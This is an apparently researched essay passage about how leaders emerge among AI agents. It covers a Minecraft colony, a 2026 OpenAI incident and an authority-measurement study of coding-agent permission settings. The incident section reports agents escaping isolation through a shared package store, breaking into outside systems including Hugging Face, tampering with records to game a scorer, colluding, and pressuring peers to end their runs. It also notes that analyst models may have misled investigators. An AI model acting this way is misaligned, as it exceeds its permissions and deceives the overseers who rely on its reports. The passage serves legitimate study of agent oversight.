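The theory of focal points predicts this kind of leader. Each agent had to write to somebody, and the first name on a list stands out. The agents were copies of one model reading the same directory, so they were likely to pick the same name. A group of different models might have split its first messages among several agents. Once Ada was receiving most of the messages, it knew more than any other agent about what the colony was doing, which gave the others a better reason to keep asking it.

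Agents then took on smaller roles. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one wheat plant and one piece of bone meal, which Minecraft players use as fertiliser. Another agent looked after the fishing rod. An agent called Ines kept a record of who was hungry and which chest held which food. Ines didn't lead the colony, but an agent that keeps the only record of a scarce resource can influence who gets it.

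An error in such a record could also affect many agents at once. *Project Sid* (2024), a report on earlier agent societies in Minecraft, describes how an agent might say it is eating a bagel when it isn't, read its own answer later, and conclude that it no longer needs food. If the agent keeping a shared food record made the same mistake about a colleague, that colleague might miss a meal.

Rules spread quickly too. Ada once threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, but a third agent picked it up and ate it. The colony reviewed the incident and decided that rations should go into chests labelled with names. The word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

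Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony never really thrived and that the agents dropped many ambitious plans after monsters killed a large number of them on the first night. The agents died 34 times, including 22 times in the first 20 minutes. They came back at once and lost only their equipment, so Ada's order to shelter may have been too cautious. But the researchers ran no colony without a central agent, so nobody knows whether such a colony would have done better.

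The same researchers also had teams of GPT agents play against teams of Claude agents. In Mindustry, a strategy game, they thought the GPT team behaved like a hive, while the Claude team had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. The GPT team won six of the seven games. This is weak evidence that a hive beats a leader, because one of two equally good teams would win at least six games about 12% of the time, and the models differed in more than how they organised themselves. The games do suggest that agents from one developer can follow a single leader in one setting and do without one in another.

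### Chance, training and stories

Civ50 was a single run. It shows that an agent can become a leader without anyone appointing it, which contradicts the claim that no AI leader arises, but it can't show how often this happens. At 95% confidence, one run with a leader implies only that leaders emerge in at least 5% of such colonies, while ten out of ten runs with a leader would raise that lower bound to about 74%.

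Some of the order in the colony may have come from training. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained this in interviews in 2026. If GPT-6.1 Sol had such training, it may have learned that groups do better when somebody coordinates them. Ada would still have become leader without being appointed, but agents without that training might not have looked for a leader.

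The setting may also have encouraged hierarchy. Stories about founding a civilisation are full of mayors, storekeepers and officials, and the agents had human names. The agents in the study by Ji and colleagues had families and randomly assigned moral outlooks that made them stricter or more lenient in judging others. Such traits can create differences between agents before they interact. The agents in Venkatesh and Cui's study had identical prompts and ordinary tasks, and those in De Marzo's study chose between two meaningless options. Stories about rulers are a poor explanation for what those agents did, but neither study showed that any agent was in charge.

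Researchers could test several of these explanations with Civ50, because its developers have published the code. They could start by shuffling the directory. If whichever agent was listed first became the leader in every run, its place in the list would explain why it led. If each agent saw the names in a different order and most of them still settled on one leader, something other than the order must have caused it, such as an early message or a useful plan.

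They could then remove the leader halfway through. The agents would be treating leadership as a convention if they turned at once to the next name on the list. If they kept working without a replacement, they may never have needed a leader. In a third version, the leader could give an order that was clearly bad for the colony, such as destroying the food stores, to test how far the others would follow it. The agents in Civ50 obeyed an order that left them short of food, but they may have thought it was good advice.

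## Agents in real systems: the July 2026 OpenAI incident and authority set by designers

The agents in Civ50 had a shared project, a directory and a way to talk. When OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, it gave each agent its own task and intended it to work in isolation, with no directory or way to talk to the others. About 1,200 of the agents found one another anyway. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some began giving the others work.

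The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the message archive and the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model for their analysis and could remove non-public information from the report.

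Each agent received a practice program and one known flaw in it, and had to use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The tasks came from a benchmark, ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into with the flaw provided. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. The group then broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, and tampered with some of its own records, mostly hoping to get a pass mark for tasks it couldn't solve.

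About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. The group therefore came close to running on a single model, but each agent would get a score only for its own task.

### How one agent came to hand out the work

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. It wasn't trying to lead other agents. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, apparently believed that the others had discovered messaging independently.

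About ten hours after that first post, a new agent arrived with exactly the same task and a much larger budget, meaning the amount of computing it could use before its run ended. It asked the founder for its notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer took the name PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a part that OpenAI redacted.)

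The founder had chosen a successor but had no authority to pass on, because the other agents had never agreed to follow the founder. PHASEONE[big] inherited information about what others had already tried, and it had more time than most of them to use it.

It sent 31 assignments by early that afternoon and hundreds over the next two days. It said it did this because too many agents were duplicating each other's work. A posted list solved the same problem for the five agents fixing faults in a program. It also reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything."

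Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. An equal share among the 533 agents active around then would have been about 0.2%, so even 5% is roughly 27 times an equal share.

PHASEONE[big]'s influence also spread through other agents. Some early agents had tried an experiment that might reveal how the scoring worked, then mostly dropped the idea. PHASEONE[big] read their reports, revived the project and put a series of agents in charge of it. Those agents recruited others to run the tests, and when one recruit looked especially promising, a dozen or more agents offered it help.

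The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. An agent at the end of such a chain might take its instructions from a recruiter and never exchange a message with PHASEONE[big].

PHASEONE[big] also assigned work on a problem of its own. It had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and believed that the scorer would disqualify it. The agents called this being "poisoned." More than 15% of its assignments concerned ways to alter agents' records, a larger share than among all the board's messages. This shows how an agent that hands out work can shift a group's priorities towards its own, although it isn't exploitation like that of the kings in SovSim, because other poisoned agents would have benefited too.

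### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents relied on a few agreed signals. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to end something under way, and VETO to block a proposal. Nothing in the report suggests that PHASEONE[big] could punish an agent that ignored it. An owner was the agent responsible for a shared file or a line of work.

These signals could work well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file, but the file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy. It hesitated to break the rule, looked up what the team had done in a similar case, and announced a countdown to allow for a veto. When none came, it restored the file. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and agreed to hold off making changes itself. B's control over the file was delegated, and D treated it as something the team could reassign.

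A veto could also stop an agent from doing something it wanted to do. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. An agent called 38148c, which was itself deeply involved in the attack on Hugging Face, vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person. 38148c needed no special rank to veto the plan, and the first agent dropped it.

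But the rules favoured whoever made a proposal. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, so the plan went ahead. If silence counts as consent, the agent that sets the deadline can decide almost alone.

Agents also broke the rules. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD, but decided to obey it anyway. Another found that somebody had changed its team's files despite its HOLD, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and began reversing the change. The change to the files is the closest thing in the report to one agent seizing something from another, and it may have been an accident.

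Anyone could post under any name, so every signal was easy to fake. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an unwanted action. An agent called CDA23 then began signing its messages cryptographically. A signature lets readers check that a message came from whoever published a particular key, but not whether that agent deserves to be obeyed. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

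CDA23 was by then an important coordinator. The investigators think it introduced signatures largely so that agents could prove who was issuing a HOLD, a VETO or permission to proceed. A group without a hierarchy would also have some use for signatures, but they are most useful to agents whose instructions others already follow.

### New work brought new coordinators

PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder first suggested looking there, and 38148c made the early breakthroughs. An agent called JAN183411 became a coordinator after its own technical success, and it and another agent, LILY, assigned others to parts of the work. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but it seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent found nothing that would help with its earlier projects.

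Agents therefore followed different coordinators as the work changed. This resembles Locke's account of early leaders, who had much authority in war but little otherwise. It also fits the theory that agents defer to a peer that knows more, since JAN183411 had just done something the others were still attempting.

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 active agents joined it, and about 700 took part in all. Most don't seem to have been following orders. The investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, with more than one allowed.

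| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its practice program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

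Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without anyone assigning them a role. Some followed the majority. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using access it had no right to, but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. Some agents noticed a problem and reported it to the board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

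Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. The eleven agents that the investigators' AI model ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by then, so this was an accidental test of removing the leaders. Activity fell sharply, but that may have been because the group also lost many ordinary members. CDA23 was coordinating the remaining agents by the next day.

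### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of passing. Several agents ran them anyway, and some of their runs ended soon afterwards. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

| Agent | What it faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
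| 53927 | A peer urged it to try something that might end its run, when it had little budget left | Accepted, announced the test and never reported back |
| An agent the report doesn't name | A peer told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath" | Accepted, believing that it was already poisoned |
| KAM1196A | A peer pressed it to keep an earlier promise | Tried to delay by two hours, then seems to have decided to go ahead |
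| EARLY[big] | Others urged it to finish early for a test, despite its very large budget | Hesitated, then agreed |
| 49903 | It had proposed a series of tests and prepared a risky one itself | Cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer |

Pressure from peers could be strong. One peer told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds" and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Now it noted that the step was irreversible and that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget. It concluded that fairness and the benefit to others outweighed these concerns.

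EARLY[big] also weighed what it would lose. It had plenty of budget left but was poisoned, and it decided that its prospects might already be "near zero." The investigators found this case too late to learn what happened next.

Agent 49903 made the opposite choice. It estimated that its test had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result. Other agents had already taken similar risks after reading its proposal.

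These cases come close to the definition of submission, because an agent that ends its run at a peer's request can't reverse the decision. But the agent gives up control over only that one choice, and it can argue, delay or refuse until it ends the run. In *Artificial Leviathan*, the robbers' subordinates lost that freedom after their first concession.

The group learned from its losses. When agent 53927 fell silent, other agents warned everyone not to repeat its test. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. An agent then told the others to end the experiment that the seven had apparently volunteered to run. The investigators didn't have time to confirm that the experiment had caused the losses.

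### Altruism, rule or a small favour

Wijk and colleagues describe the volunteers' reasoning as showing "peer altruism," and there is good evidence for this. Agents wrote that an action would help their peers but not themselves, and they freely posted discoveries that were no use for their own tasks.

The agents also didn't seem to free ride, although they had a strong incentive to. A general way to fool the scorer would have been a public good, since any agent could use it once it was posted. A selfish agent would have worked only on its own task and waited for another agent to post one. The investigators noticed no agents doing this. They found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for the same help, but these made up a very small part of the board's activity.

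But the agents that volunteered often thought they had little to lose. Suppose a poisoned agent puts its own chance of passing at 2%, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 peers by one percentage point each. On average, this would produce one extra pass among the peers. The agent should volunteer even if it cares only a fiftieth as much about a peer's pass as about its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to care at least half as much about a peer's pass as about its own.

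The group seems to have reasoned this way too. Recruiters looked for agents whose runs were nearly over. When an agent with a clean record asked about using a new technique, the agent that had developed it advised against it, because a failed attempt could poison that agent too. If the group had relied on unlimited altruism, it would have had less reason to choose volunteers so carefully.

The agents badly underestimated what they were giving up. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, and within hours of the board's creation the group had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. A poisoned agent thought it was giving up almost nothing, but it could have submitted that flag and almost certainly passed.

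PHASEONE[big] led other agents entirely by persuasion. They regularly carried out its assignments and passed parts of them on. It could also look like a self-appointed ruler, because no group of agents chose it, it assigned hundreds of jobs, and its recruiters talked others into ending their runs. But most of the group later moved to a project it didn't lead, which a Hobbesian sovereign could have prevented.

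Similar agents can cooperate easily, and this explains more of what happened. Nearly all of the agents ran on one model, many faced the same obstacle, and following a near-copy is less risky than following an unfamiliar agent. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense without context, perhaps because they were near-copies working on similar tasks. A coordinator in such a group has to provide information and divide the work, but it may not need to give the other agents a reason to cooperate.

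This explanation doesn't require the agents to be selfish. EARLY[big] still gave up a small chance for the sake of others, which an agent with no concern for the group would have kept. To estimate how much the agents cared, researchers could compare how often clean and poisoned agents volunteered when they had the same budget left. If the clean agents volunteered almost as often, altruism would explain much more of the volunteering than low stakes would.

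Training could have produced the same behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some situations. An agent trained this way might treat a peer's message as an instruction, without weighing its own interests or anyone else's.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators couldn't follow up the training explanation, because it was outside the agreed scope of their work. They also couldn't rerun the events with a different mix of agents or without PHASEONE[big], since OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

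They don't report what share of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments other agents carried out, refused or ignored, which would be the most direct measure of its authority. The 10% figure measures how often PHASEONE[big] asked, and is uncertain because it combines numbers from two ways of identifying assignments.

It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. The group did some things that no agent could have done alone, such as learning what happened after an agent submitted its answer and stopped running. But by 13 July it still had not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the teamwork was a distraction.

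Much of the report rests on AI analysis. The investigators had over a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some participants in the attack ran on the same model. The agents reading the records made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

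In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the action had been approved on the message board. In doing so, the second analyst treated the board's approval as real permission. Wijk and colleagues warn that such analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and can't rule out that they did so deliberately to deceive.

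### Orchestrators and subagents

The analysts often managed their own large nested trees of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives part of its job. The agent at the top, called an orchestrator, divides the work and collects the results. People build many systems this way so that agents can work on different parts of a large job at the same time.

Members of the message board ceded some control to PHASEONE[big], but a subagent never had the control its orchestrator holds, because somebody decided who would be in charge before the subagent existed. An orchestrator that assigns all of its subagents' work can therefore make a larger share of the decisions than PHASEONE[big] ever did, without persuading or overpowering any of them.

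The risks also differ. An agent with its own task and information could veto a bad assignment from PHASEONE[big], but a subagent may know only what its orchestrator has told it, so may be less able to spot a bad one. The person in charge may also have trouble checking the result. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three researchers had to rely on much of it without being able to verify it.

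How much an orchestrator can do, however, depends on which actions the software allows it to take alone and whether its subagents can also take them, rather than on its title.

### Measuring who can act alone

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this. It starts with a list of 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, it checks which participants could bring it about. A participant can be a human user, the main AI agent, a subagent, or an AI reviewer that approves or rejects the main agent's requests.

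Their basic unit is the minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can bring about an outcome but couldn't if any member left. If a bank clerk can pay compensation alone, the clerk is the only minimal coalition. If the bank requires a second employee to approve each payment, the minimal coalition becomes the two of them. The bank can still make the same payments, but the clerk can no longer make them alone.

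From these coalitions, Chen and colleagues calculate three measures:

- **System Authority** is the share of the 599 outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- **Authority Separation** is the average number of participants that must act together. For each outcome the system can bring about, it counts the smallest coalition that is able to do so.
- **Principal Authority** is one participant's capacity to act. For each outcome, it gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or 0 if there is none. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes.

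They applied these measures to 13 settings of three programs that let AI agents write and run code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. In Codex's "Ask for approval" setting, the main agent can cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. System Authority is therefore 597 ÷ 599, or 0.997. Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467, and the main agent's own score is (318 + 279 ÷ 2) ÷ 599 = 0.764.

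| Program and setting | Outcomes possible | Authority Separation | Main agent's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

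The names of the settings are a poor guide to these results. "Full Access" mainly removes the need for the user's approval from 279 outcomes, so the agent can act alone in every case. It adds only two new outcomes, far fewer than its name suggests. The setting therefore concentrates authority in the agent while barely changing what the system as a whole can do.

OpenCode's Plan setting is misleading in the other direction. It stops the main agent from using the normal tool for editing files, so a user might expect the agent only to make plans. But the agent can still reach all 537 outcomes without anyone's approval, because other routes remain open, including delegating to a subagent. Gemini CLI's Plan setting closes most of those routes and leaves only 76 outcomes.

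### More agents without more checks

Adding an agent can spread authority in two ways. If the new agent must approve what the first one does, neither can act alone, which Chen and colleagues call separation. If the new agent can do everything the first one can, either can act alone, which they call replication.

Subagents often have the same authority as the main agent. In Codex, those that qualify inherit the main agent's permissions and its score, which is 0.764 under "Ask for approval" and 1.000 under "Full Access". Starting ten of them adds ten agents with the same capacity as the main agent, whose own score doesn't change. In OpenCode, even the Explore subagent, which is meant to look through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent.

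This matters for the argument that subordinates might overpower the agents above them. An orchestrator that starts a Codex or OpenCode subagent may direct all of its work, but its position gives it no extra permissions, so a subagent that stopped following instructions could do as much as the orchestrator. Designers can avoid this, as they did in Gemini CLI. Its Investigator subagent scores only 0.115 in the ordinary settings because it can read files but not change them, and a subagent that answers questions about the program scores zero.

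AI reviewers separate authority, but they can also gain some of their own. In Codex's "Approve for me" setting, an AI reviewer replaces the user in approving requests. The main agent's score stays at 0.764. The reviewer's score is 0.457, compared with 0.233 for the user under "Ask for approval", because the reviewer can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself. A company that chose this setting to save its staff from approving requests would add a second powerful agent as well as a check on the first.

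The scores treat careless and careful reviewers the same. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that people accept most permission requests, so an average of 1.467 participants may overstate how much real checking takes place. It may also overstate checking if an AI reviewer runs on the same model as the agent it reviews and tends to make the same mistakes.

The measures also count all 599 outcomes equally, although reading a password file may matter much more than changing an ordinary document. They describe what participants could do in particular versions of the software, not how likely they are to do it. The researchers found that some approval checks could be avoided and reported this to OpenAI and OpenCode, neither of which had confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

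Principal Authority doesn't show who gives instructions to whom. PHASEONE[big] had more computing time than most of its peers, but nothing suggests that it had permissions they lacked, so it would probably have scored about the same as the agents it directed. A Codex orchestrator and its subagents would also score the same, even if every instruction came from the orchestrator. Finding the leader in either group requires a record of who asked for what and who complied.

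The results also depend on finding every route to an outcome, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some. Missing even one can matter a lot, as OpenAI's tests show. Each agent was supposed to be alone, unable to lead or follow any other, but they all used the same software store. Within a day of the first message on the main board, one agent was assigning work to the others.
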